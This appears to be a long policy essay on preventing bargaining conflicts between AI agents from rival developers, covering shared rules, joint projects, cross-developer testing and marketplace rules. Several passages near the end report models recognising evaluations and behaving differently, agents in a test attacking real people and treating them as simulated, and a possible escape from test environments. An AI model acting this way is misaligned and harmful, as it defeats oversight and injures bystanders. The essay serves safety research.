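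Such a community is beginning to form. In June 2024 the Cooperative AI Foundation held a retreat for researchers from companies, universities and non-profits, where participants noted that evaluations of powerful AI rarely consider interactions between systems. The foundation also worked with Google DeepMind and several universities to organise a contest on how well language-model agents cooperate. These activities spread awareness among researchers, but they are some way from an agreement between companies.

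Technical standards are further along, because businesses need their agents to connect. *Who Governs the Machine?* (Kurtz and Krawiecka, 2026) describes the two main protocols. The Model Context Protocol connects an agent to tools and data. The Agent-to-Agent Protocol, which Google published in April 2025, lets agents from different organisations find each other and delegate tasks. Each agent publishes an Agent Card, a file that lists its abilities, the kinds of input and output it supports and how others should authenticate themselves.

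Public bodies and industry groups are working on related problems. In 2026 the cybersecurity centre of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) began a project on identity and authorisation for software and AI agents. In February 2026 the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, published a framework in which agents earn more autonomy in four stages by showing that they are trustworthy.

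Kurtz and Krawiecka describe this work as dealing with who an agent is, what it can do and what it may access. None of it covers bargaining, so two agents could exchange correctly formatted messages and still reject each other's terms.

An Agent Card would be an obvious place to declare an agent's bargaining rule. Adding a line for it would be easy, but agreeing on what the line should mean and checking that the agent behaves as declared would be much harder. Kurtz and Krawiecka find that delegation through the Agent-to-Agent Protocol still lacks accountability that others can verify. They also warn that frameworks for governing agents start to go out of date before practitioners adopt them, which could also happen to a bargaining standard.

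### The limits set by competition law

Competitors that agree on how their products negotiate may break the law. Torges notes that antitrust rules could be decisive for commercial developers, but does not settle how much coordination those rules allow. American and European law both prohibit companies from making agreements that unreasonably restrict competition, and authorities are harshest on price-fixing. They are more tolerant of technical standards, especially if any company can help write them and none has to follow them.

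The content of the agreement would therefore matter a great deal. When agents buy and sell, a rule for dividing gains is close to a rule for setting prices. If every developer trained its agents to settle halfway between the seller's cost and the buyer's limit, a few AI companies would set the terms of trade in thousands of markets. A rule against aggressive bargaining might also keep prices high, as in the petrol station case.

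An agreement that dealt only with destructive conflict would be easier to defend. Developers might agree, for instance, that their systems will not make irrevocable threats, or that the systems will follow a set procedure when negotiations break down. Their agents could still compete on price as hard as before. Developers could further reduce the legal risk by publishing the agreement, opening their own talks to others and asking the authorities for their view in advance, which American companies can do through the Justice Department. But such a narrow agreement would not cover everyday bargaining.

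### Failed talks and commitment races

Developers may understand the problem and still fail to agree on a rule. They could then adopt one of the safe Pareto improvements described earlier, which would only make a conflict less harmful. This is less ambitious than a shared standard of fairness, but no developer would have to give up hope of winning.

Telling developers about the problem could make it worse by starting a commitment race. In Torges's model, the developer that moves first gets its favourite rule. A developer that learns this has a reason to bind its system to a demanding rule as early as possible. If a rival does the same before learning of that commitment, the two systems will be unable to agree.

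The concert payoffs show how strong the temptation is. Suppose that if both developers wait, they toss a coin to choose the rule, which is worth 2.5 to each:

| | Second developer waits | Second developer commits |
|---|---|---|
| First developer waits | 2.5, 2.5 | 2, 3 |
| First developer commits | 3, 2 | 0, 0 |

A developer does better by committing if it thinks its rival is less than 20% likely to commit. If both committing would cause a disaster in which each side loses 100, the developer does better by committing only if it thinks that likelihood is below about 0.5%.

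This suggests that what developers are told affects whether they rush to commit. A developer that learns only that the first mover wins has a reason to hurry, but understanding how bad it would be if both developers committed gives it a strong reason to wait. However, a developer that is almost certain its rival will be too frightened to commit can still gain by committing itself.

Developers have some protection here too if they don't know who would gain, because a developer that doesn't know which rule favours it doesn't know what to commit to. Keeping quiet about the problem would not be much safer. Torges published the argument in 2021, so any company that wants to exploit it can read it, and training can fix a system's demands by accident even if nobody sets out to race. Those who warn developers could lower the risk by presenting a possible agreement together with the problem. They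 could also ask developers to commit to a procedure for talks before anyone commits to a rule. These points make a race seem less likely, but they rest on a simple model and not on evidence of how companies behave.

### Who has to know what

For an agreement to work, the leaders of the main developers must know that well-built systems can come into conflict even when everyone would lose from it. The staff who train the systems and write their guidelines must know which of their choices affect bargaining. Each company also needs a way to check that the others' systems behave as agreed, and competition authorities must be able to tell a safety agreement from a cartel. An agreement is more likely to work if nobody knows too precisely who will gain from each rule.

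Developers that do not foresee the conflict have no reason to join such talks, so this approach achieves little if no developer foresees it. It could still help if some do. They could put a common rule into their guidelines or a popular protocol, and other developers might then adopt it because their customers' agents had to work with those systems. But these other developers would not understand the rule's purpose, and if their own system bargained differently, they might not notice until it met another system.

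## Building one joint system instead of several

Compatible systems still have to bargain with each other, and their developers may have overlooked a difference that makes the bargaining fail. Developers could avoid this by building one joint system, either through a shared engineering project between otherwise separate companies or through a full merger.

### What a joint system would solve

Torges considers a joint system the better protection against conflict. If every developer takes part, no rival system exists for it to bargain with. The developers also don't have to find out which priors and fairness rules separate systems have learned. (A single model can still run as many agents for different owners, and those agents might clash.)

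The developers still have to bargain over who owns the joint system and how it should weigh their goals. But if these talks fail, the developers can go back to separate projects, whereas failed talks between powerful AI systems could end in war.

A joint project is also harder to leave than an agreement on bargaining rules. A company can drop a shared rule when it trains its next model, but one that has pooled its staff, money and computers would have to rebuild much of what it gave up in order to leave.

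The other main benefit is that the partners stop racing each other. According to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), AI executives and researchers increasingly believe they cannot safely slow the race on their own, because a company that does so may fall behind. Partners in one project can spend more time on safety without losing ground to each other. This would help most in a close race. Torges tends to favour a joint system in that case, but leaves open whether pooling resources would speed up AI development and create new dangers.

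### Comparing the costs of the two agreements

Developers will weigh what each arrangement would gain them once their systems are in use against what it would cost to set up and maintain. To compare the costs, Torges draws on new institutional economics, which studies why organisations sometimes contract with each other and sometimes merge. An agreement on compatible systems resembles a contract, and a joint system resembles a merger.

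| Type of cost | Compatible systems | Joint system |
|---|---|---|
| Search: finding partners | Small, because the leading developers are few and know each other | Small, for the same reason |
| Bargaining: settling the terms | Uncertain, because technical standards are complicated | Uncertain, because shared institutions are complicated too |
| Governance and enforcement: running the arrangement and preventing cheating | Small, because a developer that drops the shared rule harms itself | Large, because separate teams must learn to work as one |

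The two approaches differ clearly only in the last row, where compatible systems do better. Their advantage grows with the number of developers. A new developer can adopt a published bargaining rule with little burden on anyone else, but one who joins a joint project wants a share of the ownership and a say in the system's goals, so the existing partners have to give up some of their own.

Torges tentatively concludes that these costs will lead developers to favour compatible systems, and knows of no case where organisations merged or built a single system to solve a coordination problem. They usually adopted a standard instead. This is limited evidence about AI, since most standards cover things like the shape of a plug, where failure is inconvenient rather than catastrophic.

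Higher stakes could make a joint system worth its extra cost. Suppose it costs the partners 50 more than compatible systems but removes a 1% chance of disaster. If the partners count the harm to everyone, which they put at 10,000, the joint system reduces the expected loss by 100 and is worth building. If they count only their own loss of 1,000, the reduction is 10, too little to justify the extra cost. Torges therefore expects strong reasons for a joint system when there are only a few developers, none of them a state, and they understand and care about what is at stake for humanity. Competing national projects may be far more reluctant.

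So far the leading companies have mostly sought agreements that keep them separate. In September 2026 OpenAI said it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). In November OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may surpass people, and prove that they have adequate safeguards before passing each one.

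This fits Torges's prediction, but capability limits, unlike a shared bargaining rule, are not self-enforcing, because a developer may gain by secretly exceeding them. Someone therefore has to check compliance, and Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the proposal does not specify who. If developers want to end the race as well as prevent conflict, separate systems may need costly enforcement too, and so lose much of their advantage.

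### Why projects have merged before

Developers might also build a joint system for reasons unrelated to conflict. Torges thinks the most likely reason is to move faster by pooling talent or money.

Under the Quebec Agreement of 1943, Britain and the United States combined their work on the atomic bomb. Britain could not build one alone at the time, and the Americans seem to have believed that British scientists could help with parts of the project. The agreement shows that states will share work even on a decisive weapon when each has something the other needs. Two AI companies could be in a similar position if the engineers who know how to build the most advanced system are divided between them. But the partnership between Britain and the United States did not last. In 1946 the US Congress restricted the sharing of nuclear secrets, and Britain tested its own bomb in 1952. A joint project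 can therefore end with each partner building a separate system.

CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, shows that cost can bring countries together. No single European country could afford the machines, and all of them wanted to stop their physicists from moving abroad. CERN also helped to build trust after the Second World War, but Torges doubts that the wish to build trust would do much to unite national AI projects, because AI has too much strategic value.

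NASA could not raise enough money at home for the International Space Station, so it turned to European allies. Russia, a former rival, joined because it had unique experience of running space stations. This shows that former rivals can work together when one has skills the other lacks, though the space race between them had already ended.

Torges considers two other motives less likely. Companies might share the cost of a huge model because a failure could ruin any company that funded one alone. Governments might share the cost of basic research if they expected new algorithms to spread across borders, since each would otherwise prefer to let the others pay.

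None of these motives guarantees that only one system remains, and partners often join forces to beat a rival. If five developers each build a system, ten pairs of systems could clash. If three of them merge, three systems remain and only three pairs could clash, but the merged project's system may be more powerful than any of the original five.

### OpenAI's promise to help a rival

Developers could also end up with one system if one of them gives up its own project to help another. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI worried that the last stage of AGI development would become a race without enough time for safety. It promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI before it did. OpenAI would settle the details case by case, but a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed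 within two years.

Torges reads OpenAI's promise as an attempt to prevent a dangerous race rather than to help OpenAI succeed. The promise also has the advantage that it would not reduce competition until a rival is close to AGI. However, it left OpenAI to judge whether a rival shared its values and was careful enough, and gave nobody else a way to enforce the promise.

In April 2026 OpenAI published new principles that leave out the promise to stop competing. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) expects periods when OpenAI will have to collaborate with governments, international agencies and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious problems before going further. This commits OpenAI only to cooperating at times. In *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here’s what’s changing*, Desmarais (2026) compared the new principles with the earlier document and also found no mention of stepping aside. Altman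 promises to be open about how and why OpenAI's principles change, but does not explain this omission.

However, OpenAI's old charter, including the full promise, was still on its website on 24 June 2026, two months after the new principles appeared. Earlier that month, in its public policy agenda, OpenAI (2026) had said that the new principles guide its work. A rival close to AGI could therefore point to the promise but would be unwise to rely on it.

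### Proposals to merge the leading developers

In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Altman and approached Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, about replacing him as chief executive and merging the two companies. Amodei declined both offers, according to 新智元's *奥特曼曝出SI三大终局！最强AI只剩一家，否则熔掉全世界GPU* (2026), a Chinese article that credits the story to Reuters. Altman returned to OpenAI within days.

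The idea came up again in October 2026, when Altman told OpenAI's staff about three proposals for developing AI safely, according to The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI*. One was an international inspection agency like the one for nuclear energy. Another, which Altman called the "Demis plan" after Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, would merge the main AI companies into a body like CERN, or channel their work through it, and supply new models to cooperating countries. In the third, one company would get far enough ahead to cut off everyone else's computing power, which Altman called a bad outcome.

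According to *Altman提出AI发展的三条“终局之路”*, 龙's Chinese summary of the report, Altman preferred the inspection agency. He also acknowledged that both the agency and the merger would require large-scale coordination, and said that OpenAI could not currently give ground to its competitors. These accounts rely on unnamed insiders. If they are accurate, OpenAI has not pursued a joint system even though it knows that one is possible and would end the race.

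Competition law is a further obstacle, because authorities can block mergers between rivals. Even talk of cooperation can lead to a lawsuit. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) describes a case in which four consumers accuse Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI of agreeing to slow AI development, and base their complaint on the companies' public statements. The case is not about a merger, but it suggests that the leading developers would want government approval before attempting one.

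### The dangers of having only one project

A joint system could be a bad idea even if it prevented conflict. *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by the research organisation Forethought, compares a single Western project with several competing ones. Forethought guesses that centralising would probably do more harm than good, but stresses that this is very uncertain.

Its main concern is concentrated power. Competing developers have to sell their best systems to keep up, which gives many people access to those systems. The developers also have the expertise and the motive to expose each other's misconduct. A single project would have no competitors to push it to sell access or to expose its misconduct, and it would probably work more closely with the US government. A small group could then find it easier to seize permanent control, for example by giving the system a hidden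 loyalty that no outside expert could discover. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* considers an extreme case, in which the first project to build AGI could become a de facto world government.

A project could limit its own power by letting many companies adapt and sell its models, or by accepting a ban on political lobbying. Forethought considers such rules less reliable than competition, because a project that has become very powerful could abandon them.

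If a single project's system turned out to be misaligned, no comparable system would exist to oppose it. Thieves would have fewer security systems to attack, and the project could spend more on protecting itself, but it would also be a more tempting target. Forethought cannot tell whether security would improve overall. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025), which takes no position on whether to centralise, warns that a careless project could damage national security more than the present situation does.

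Developers in a joint project would still have to settle disputes over which rule of fairness to use, as in the uneven concert game. Arguing within one organisation is safer than a clash between two powerful systems, but a change of leadership could reopen the argument. Torges accepts that if these disputes prove harder to resolve than bargaining between systems, separate systems might be the better choice.

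Finally, some rivals may stay out of a joint project. A Western project would not include China, and Forethought notes that pooling computing power might give the West a larger lead and more time to be careful, but might also lead China to centralise and speed up in response. New competitors could also appear in the West. If training a system costs 100 and the market is worth 250, two projects that split the market would each make a profit of 25, so a second company has a reason to enter unless the law prevents it.

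Some designs fall between one project and several. Forethought describes one in which a central project would do only the initial training and safety testing, and private companies would then adapt and sell models slightly behind its best. In another, developers would stay separate but need a central body's approval to train much more capable systems. Forethought expects the quality of the design to matter more than the number of projects. The first design would still leave several companies' agents bargaining with each other, and so would the second unless the central body also dealt with conflict.

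### What the partners would have to understand

Developers need to understand the danger of conflict well enough to give up their independence and build a joint system to prevent it. This takes more conviction than adopting a shared bargaining rule. Their engineers need to know less about how separate systems might clash, because the partners' systems will never interact, but they do need a way to combine the partners' goals in one system. Governments must understand the case for the merger and its dangers well enough to allow it while limiting the project's power.

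Developers who merge to save money or share talent don't need to know any of this, and they remove the risk of conflict between their own systems just as completely. But if they merge for those reasons, they may not consider how their joint system should bargain with the systems of developers who stayed out.

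## Requiring systems to be tested against each other before release

Torges suggests measures for developers who remain unaware of the problem. Unlike shared bargaining rules and joint systems, these measures don't depend on developers wanting to prevent conflict. Shared training environments or tournaments would show developers how their systems interact with others, and requiring each new system to be tested against those already in use would make it adapt to them.

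### Tournaments and shared training

In a shared training environment, systems from different laboratories learn while they interact. Suppose two developers place their buying and selling agents in one simulated market. Whenever a buyer and a seller fail to make a deal that would have suited them both, each loses reward, so training moves each towards terms the other accepts. The engineers don't need to work out why the early deals failed. Because both systems adapt at once, neither developer gains by having been first.

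Shared training requires a lot of trust, though, because each developer has to let a rival's system learn from its own. The leading developers forbid customers to use their models' output to train competing models. The systems also adapt only to the partners they train with, so an agent that has learned to trade with four others may still clash with a fifth.

A tournament is easier to arrange, because each developer enters a finished system and gets the results back. What developers learn depends on how the organisers score the systems. Ranking systems by how far they beat their opponents encourages the mild spite described earlier. If the ranking uses the total gain of both sides, a system that accepts every offer does well, although no developer would want to sell it. The organisers could instead report how much of the possible gain each pair lost and, separately, how the pair divided the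 rest. In the earlier example of the used machine, a deal at any price between the two sides' limits loses nothing, and a failure to agree loses $2,000.

A developer that expects no conflict between its system and others has little reason to enter a tournament voluntarily, except perhaps for publicity. Testing would have to be mandatory to include the developers who know least about the risk of conflict.

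### How a duty to test could work

Torges does not specify a testing procedure. The tester would need a set of reference systems to run against each new one. This set would include the most widely used systems and a few that bargain in unusual ways. A public institute or an independent laboratory would be better suited to maintain the set than rival developers, who profit from a competitor's delay. It could buy access to released systems, but developers can update a model without changing its name, so the tester would need fixed copies to compare results over time.

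The tester would then choose the scenarios, which should cover more than simple haggling because two agents may easily agree on the price of a used machine and still clash elsewhere. They should include situations with several fair agreements that favour different sides, as in the uneven concert game, and threats that one side may take for a bluff. They should also include everyday work, such as two coding agents with incompatible orders for the same files. Each agent would need instructions like those a real customer gives, including orders never to back down. The tester would keep some scenarios secret and replace them regularly so that developers could not train their systems specifically for the test.

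A newcomer may fail because it negotiates badly or because it negotiates differently. To tell these apart, the tester would compare how it does with a copy of itself and how it does with others. With invented figures, the results might look like this:

| Who negotiates | Agreements in 100 negotiations |
|---|---|
| Newcomer with a copy of itself | 96 |
| Reference systems with each other | 90 |
| Newcomer with reference systems | 61 |

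The newcomer can negotiate, since it does well with its copy, and the scenarios are not too hard, because the reference systems do well with each other. The 61 agreements therefore suggest a mismatch between the newcomer and the reference systems. If the newcomer had also reached only 61 agreements with its copy, it would probably just be a poor negotiator, and its developer could have found that out without testing it against other systems.

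The pass mark could be fixed, such as 85 agreements, or relative, such as at most ten fewer agreements than the reference systems reach among themselves. A relative mark allows for hard scenarios, but it also lets a new system fail to reach agreement as often as the systems already in use. Neither mark would detect collusion, because two pricing agents that keep prices high would agree every time. The tester would also have to measure the effect on customers.

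An average can also obscure rare disasters. If a system starts a ruinous conflict in one in 1,000 negotiations, a test of 100 negotiations will miss it about nine times in ten. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in 1,000, the tester needs about 3,000 negotiations without such a conflict, because the chance of seeing none at that rate is 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.05.

A developer whose system failed would receive records of the failed negotiations, retrain the system and submit it for another test. The regulator would block release after a serious failure, but after a mild one it might allow release with limits, such as a cap on the contracts the system may sign or a requirement that a human approve any threat before the system makes it.

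A new system can fail the test without being at fault. It may follow a different rule of fairness from the reference systems, and an impartial judge might prefer either rule. The new system has to change only because it is the one whose release the regulator can still block.

### The reward for being first

A duty to test would give the developer that moves first its favourite rule, as in the model described earlier, even if the second developer had not foreseen a clash. With the payoffs of the concert game, developer B would discover the clash in the test, adopt developer A's rule and get 2 instead of 0. A would get 3 only because it came first. Torges concedes that the duty might therefore make developers race harder to deploy.

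If A and B are equally likely to finish first, each expects 2.5. If A can raise its chance to 80% by cutting its safety work short, it expects 2.8 (0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 2). B has the same incentive. If both cut their safety work short, their chances are even again and each expects 2.5, but both release systems made with less care.

This drawback is smaller for developers who don't see the problem, because they don't know that releasing first is an advantage. They would soon learn this under the testing requirement, since a company that has had to retrain its system to suit a rival's will want to release first next time.

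A neutral reference convention would remove most of the reward for releasing a system first. A standards body would publish a bargaining rule and a reference system that follows it, and every developer, including the first, would have to pass a test against that system. If the convention settled the concert game with a coin toss that both sides can see, A and B would each have an expected payoff of 2.5, no matter who finished first. Any convention might favour someone, but the body could choose one before developers know whom it favours. If the body copied the most popular system, the first mover would regain its advantage.

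Regulators could also treat all systems submitted within the same six months as equals and draw lots to decide which must adapt. Or they could limit the duty to adapt to ruinous conflicts and leave alone how systems divide ordinary gains. The first mover could then no longer use the test to impose its terms of trade, though its system would still shape how later ones respond to threats.

### The number of combinations

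Ten systems form 45 pairs (10 × 9 ÷ 2) and 120 groups of three (10 × 9 × 8 ÷ 6). Groups of three matter because two agents that agree when alone may fail to agree when a third can outbid one of them. An eleventh system adds 10 pairs and 45 groups of three. At 3,000 negotiations per pair, testing the new system against each of the other ten takes 30,000 negotiations for one scenario and 600,000 for twenty.

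Updates increase the amount of testing required. If ten developers each release four versions a year and test every version against the other nine developers' systems, they have to test 360 pairs a year. Testing each version against one neutral reference system takes only 40 tests, but two systems that each work well with the reference system may still conflict with each other. A sensible compromise would be to test every version against the reference system and also test a sample of direct pairings, chosen partly at random and partly by how often the two systems meet and how much damage they could do.

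### What developers and institutes test now

Most exercises involving several developers still test their systems one at a time. In summer 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's public models. Anthropic placed the models in simulated high-stakes situations, often over long conversations, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI Anthropic cross tests expose jailbreak and misuse risks*. The exercise showed that competitors can give each other enough access for a test, but it did not have their models negotiate or work together.

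Government institutes have done much the same. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tests advanced models before release and has joined institutes from other countries in several testing exercises. The third, in July 2025, examined whether agents leak sensitive information, assist fraud or can carry out cyberattacks. The institutes shared the testing but did not study how one developer's agent treats another's.

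Concordia, the Cooperative AI Foundation's 2024 contest, tested separately designed agents together. Contestants wrote agents that had to deal with unfamiliar agents in text-based scenarios such as haggling. However, they designed only the parts of the agent around the language model and did not train their own models. The contest therefore could not show what happens when two companies train their models separately, which is the situation Torges considers dangerous.

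Cross-developer testing could use the same arrangement that METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI, used for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Several companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning. METR wrote a private report for each company, let the companies approve which non-public facts it could disclose, and then published a joint report.

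Since late 2026, outside assessors have also worked inside companies. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for a METR team. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months looking for signs that models try to undermine the controls on them. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that METR will search for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) and that Goodfire will analyse the inner workings of models. Transluce will review OpenAI's own alignment tests.

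All these tasks concern one company's models at a time. METR now works inside two rival companies, so it would be well placed to run their systems together if both companies agreed.

Researchers quoted in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) consider OpenAI's terms too narrow, partly because no assessor can read the company's internal messages. For cross-developer testing, access to those messages matters less than permission to bring in a competitor's model for testing, which companies may be even less willing to give.

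### How Europe tests trading algorithms

Financial regulators have long had to deal with separately built programs that share a market. Since January 2018, the European Union's Delegated Regulation 2017/589 has required investment firms to test their trading algorithms away from the live market before using them. A firm must check that its algorithm does not contribute to disorderly trading and still works in stressed markets. It must then introduce the algorithm cautiously, with limits such as the size of its orders and the number of exchanges it uses. Every year, the firm must check that its systems can handle twice the highest number of messages they dealt with in the previous six months.

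Under Delegated Regulation 2017/584, exchanges must offer their members a simulator that imitates the live market as realistically as possible, including disorderly conditions. They must also require members to certify that they have tested their algorithms.

Trading firms test their algorithms against an exchange and a simulated market, so they never have to hand them to a competitor. This protects trade secrets and avoids a separate test for every pair of algorithms. But a simulator that only replays old orders can't show how rival programs would react to a new one, and bargaining failure depends on those reactions. Firms also certify their own tests, so a firm could follow the rules honestly and still miss a problem. To test AI agents this way, the simulator's operator would have to include other developers' systems, or at least convincing substitutes.

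### How engineers test new traffic rules for the internet

Internet congestion control is a closer parallel. When too many computers send data over the same link, they have to slow down. Each computer's congestion-control algorithm determines how quickly it slows down and speeds up again. A computer whose algorithm never slows it down can leave the others with almost no capacity. *Specifying New Congestion Control Algorithms*, by Duke and Fairhurst, sets out how the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes the internet's technical standards, should assess new algorithms.

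Reviewers consider how an algorithm behaves when it is the only one using a link and how it behaves beside others, much like the comparison in the table above. Studying an algorithm on its own can already reveal serious faults. When several data streams using the first version of Google's BBR algorithm shared a link with little room for waiting data, they kept losing data. Later versions fixed this. To see how an algorithm behaves beside others, developers must test it against the IETF's standard algorithms, and reviewers should also consider non-standard ones in wide use. Reviewers look at delays and lost data as well as unequal shares of capacity.

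Duke and Fairhurst count serious harm to existing traffic against a new algorithm, but they set no general pass mark and do not require it to match established algorithms strictly, which leaves room for improvement. Two standard algorithms, Reno and CUBIC, let long queues of data build up, which disrupts video calls and games. Requiring new algorithms to behave exactly like them could have preserved that fault. Requiring new AI systems to fit in with the first one on the market could likewise preserve its faults.

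The weakness of this precedent is enforcement. Duke and Fairhurst acknowledge that developers do not need the IETF's approval to deploy an algorithm, so a developer that sees no problem can skip the assessment. CUBIC handled a significant share of internet connections before anyone submitted a description of it to the IETF in 2015, and Google used BBR widely without waiting for approval. A law could close this gap, for instance by adding cross-developer testing to the safety evaluations that are already part of the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI.

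In both precedents, testing continues into the first period of use. European firms start new algorithms under limits, and the IETF advises using experimental algorithms only where someone is measuring the results and can switch the algorithms off. AI regulators could likewise let a new agent deal at first with only a few counterparts and for small sums, then widen its permissions as the results come in.

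### Trade secrets

A tester has to run an unreleased system but does not need to know its design or training data. The records of its negotiations are more sensitive, because a rival could use them to work out the lowest offer the system accepts and exploit this after release. The tester could reduce the risk by showing each developer only the messages its own system sent and received, and hiding the other system's instructions and private reasoning. This would make it harder for developers to find out why a negotiation failed, so the tester would have to explain the cause without revealing the other side's limits.

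Secrecy also makes the results harder for outsiders to check. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, OpenAI can ask for similar removals, and Transluce may not publish results about models OpenAI uses only internally. Both assessors may still disclose whether such restrictions affected their conclusions. In cross-developer testing, both companies would want a veto, and each would have a reason to remove anything that made its own system look responsible for a clash.

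### Unrealistic scenarios and suspicious models

A test is useful only if systems behave in it as they would in real use. Choosing scenarios is difficult because there are so many possibilities. VentureBeat reported that Anthropic, discussing its exchange with OpenAI, argued that no single research team could explore all the useful ideas for tests. A tester that considers only haggling may approve agents that later conflict over files. The tester could ask several developers and deployers for scenarios and add cases from real incidents.

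Realistic tests can also be dangerous, because they give agents real abilities. In a cybersecurity test run by UK AISI in July 2026, agents with internet access took sustained action against real people who had nothing to do with the task. UK AISI paused its riskiest evaluations. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that, before resuming most of its work, the institute restricted internet access, began to monitor tests in real time and reconsidered their design. A test with several agents needs at least as much protection, since one agent might help another escape the test environment. But sealing the environment more tightly makes it less like the outside world and easier to recognise as a test.

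Models already often suspect that they are being tested. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. In one of the institute's pre-release tests, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of runs whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings.

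A model that considers whether it is being tested does not necessarily act differently as a result. Anthropic looked inside its models for signs that suspicion of being tested had influenced a choice, and found them in 43% of test records for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) objects that the company says little about how much this suspicion changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

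A system that suspects it is in a bargaining test might concede more than usual because cooperation looks like the right answer, then pass the test and clash with other systems after release. Or it might take more risks because it thinks nothing is real. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, studied simulated versions of the July incident and found evidence of the second problem. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were part of a simulation. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies.

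They advise testers to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model believes it is in a simulation. In cross-developer testing, the regulator would therefore learn more from a failure than from a pass. A system's suspicion that it is being tested may also hide some problems better than others. The system can hold back its aggression if it guesses that the tester dislikes aggression, but it can't easily correct an unusual belief about how often others bluff if it doesn't know which belief the tester considers normal. Testers could check for distortion by comparing test results with records of real negotiations after release.

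Testing at release comes too late to prevent some conflicts. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI's autonomous systems attacked another AI company, because the problem arose much earlier in development. To prevent such attacks, a testing requirement would have to cover powerful systems that developers use internally.

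### Who needs to understand the problem

Mandatory testing requires less understanding from developers than the other measures discussed so far. A developer only needs to know that it must submit its system and have engineers who can correct a failure. The engineers can do this by trial and error, but if they don't know what caused the failure, they may just train the system to yield to the reference systems, and it could still conflict with other systems.

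The tester needs knowledge that developers lack. It must know how differences in fairness rules and starting beliefs lead to conflict, so that it can choose scenarios that reveal those differences. It must also be able to distinguish a mismatch from poor negotiating, and cooperation from collusion. The regulator must understand enough to impose the duty on developers who see no need for it, and to notice when a test serves the first mover more than the public. Deployers must know which instructions to their agents would invalidate the results. If the tester overlooks some kind of conflict, developers will probably overlook it too, and they may conclude from a pass that they have nothing to worry about.

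## Setting rules for the places where AI agents meet

Tests before release can miss conflicts that nobody anticipated, so policymakers can also set rules for the shared environments where agents meet. These rules apply to every agent that enters, even if its developer did not foresee the conflict. Traffic lights work in a similar way, preventing collisions between drivers who know nothing about each other.

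The operator of a marketplace can see conflicts better than any developer, because its records cover both sides of a failed deal. It can slow down or exclude an agent without knowing how anyone trained it. Its rules also apply to every agent there, so no agent loses out by obeying them. Voluntary restraint is less likely to last, according to *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a Gradient Institute report for the Australian government. An agent that takes only its fair share of a common resource soon loses out to agents that take more.

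An operator can also choose between several fair agreements, for example by tossing the coin in the concert game and announcing the result to both sides. It can do this even if the agents' developers have never heard of the game. However, an agent whose training has committed it to its own standard of fairness may still refuse the chosen agreement.

*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025), by Chan and colleagues, describes three uses for shared systems outside the agents: tracing actions to those responsible, shaping how agents interact, and detecting and remedying harm.

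### Tying an action to someone responsible

The victim of a broken deal can't seek compensation without knowing whose agent broke it. To make agents traceable, an issuer can verify who deploys each one, enter it in a registry and give it an ID. The agent then signs its offers with a cryptographic key, and anyone can check the signature against the registry.

IDs also make it possible to combine records from different companies. When agents from two companies clash, each company usually has records only of what its own agents did. Reid and colleagues suggest a shared log that nobody can alter unnoticed, in which each company signs the record of its agents' actions. The signature stops the company from changing its account later, though it does not prove that the record is true.

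Reputation systems depend on IDs too, because an agent that cheats could otherwise return under a new name. One owner could also register many agents that recommend each other. On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, security researchers traced more than 1.5 million agents to about 17,000 people, an average of roughly 88 agents per person.

*A Wake-Up Call for Governance of Multi-Agent AI Interactions* (Fernández Ashman and Bieńkiewicz, 2025) compares agent IDs to the system that broadcasts a ship's position, speed and ownership. Some payment companies already have something similar to agent IDs. For example, Mastercard's Agent Pay, which launched in Australia in January 2026, lets the shop and the banks recognise that an agent made a purchase on the cardholder's behalf.

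An ID helps mainly after something has gone wrong, or by making deployers more careful because they expect to be held responsible for the damage, but it does not make two agents compatible.

### Limits on speed and permissions

Some conflicts arise because agents can act so often. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which agents managed queues of jobs on a system with limited capacity. With no other way to coordinate, they flooded the system with requests, up to 30 a second. In one run they made 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117 jobs. A quota for each agent would have prevented the flood even if no agent or developer had anticipated it.

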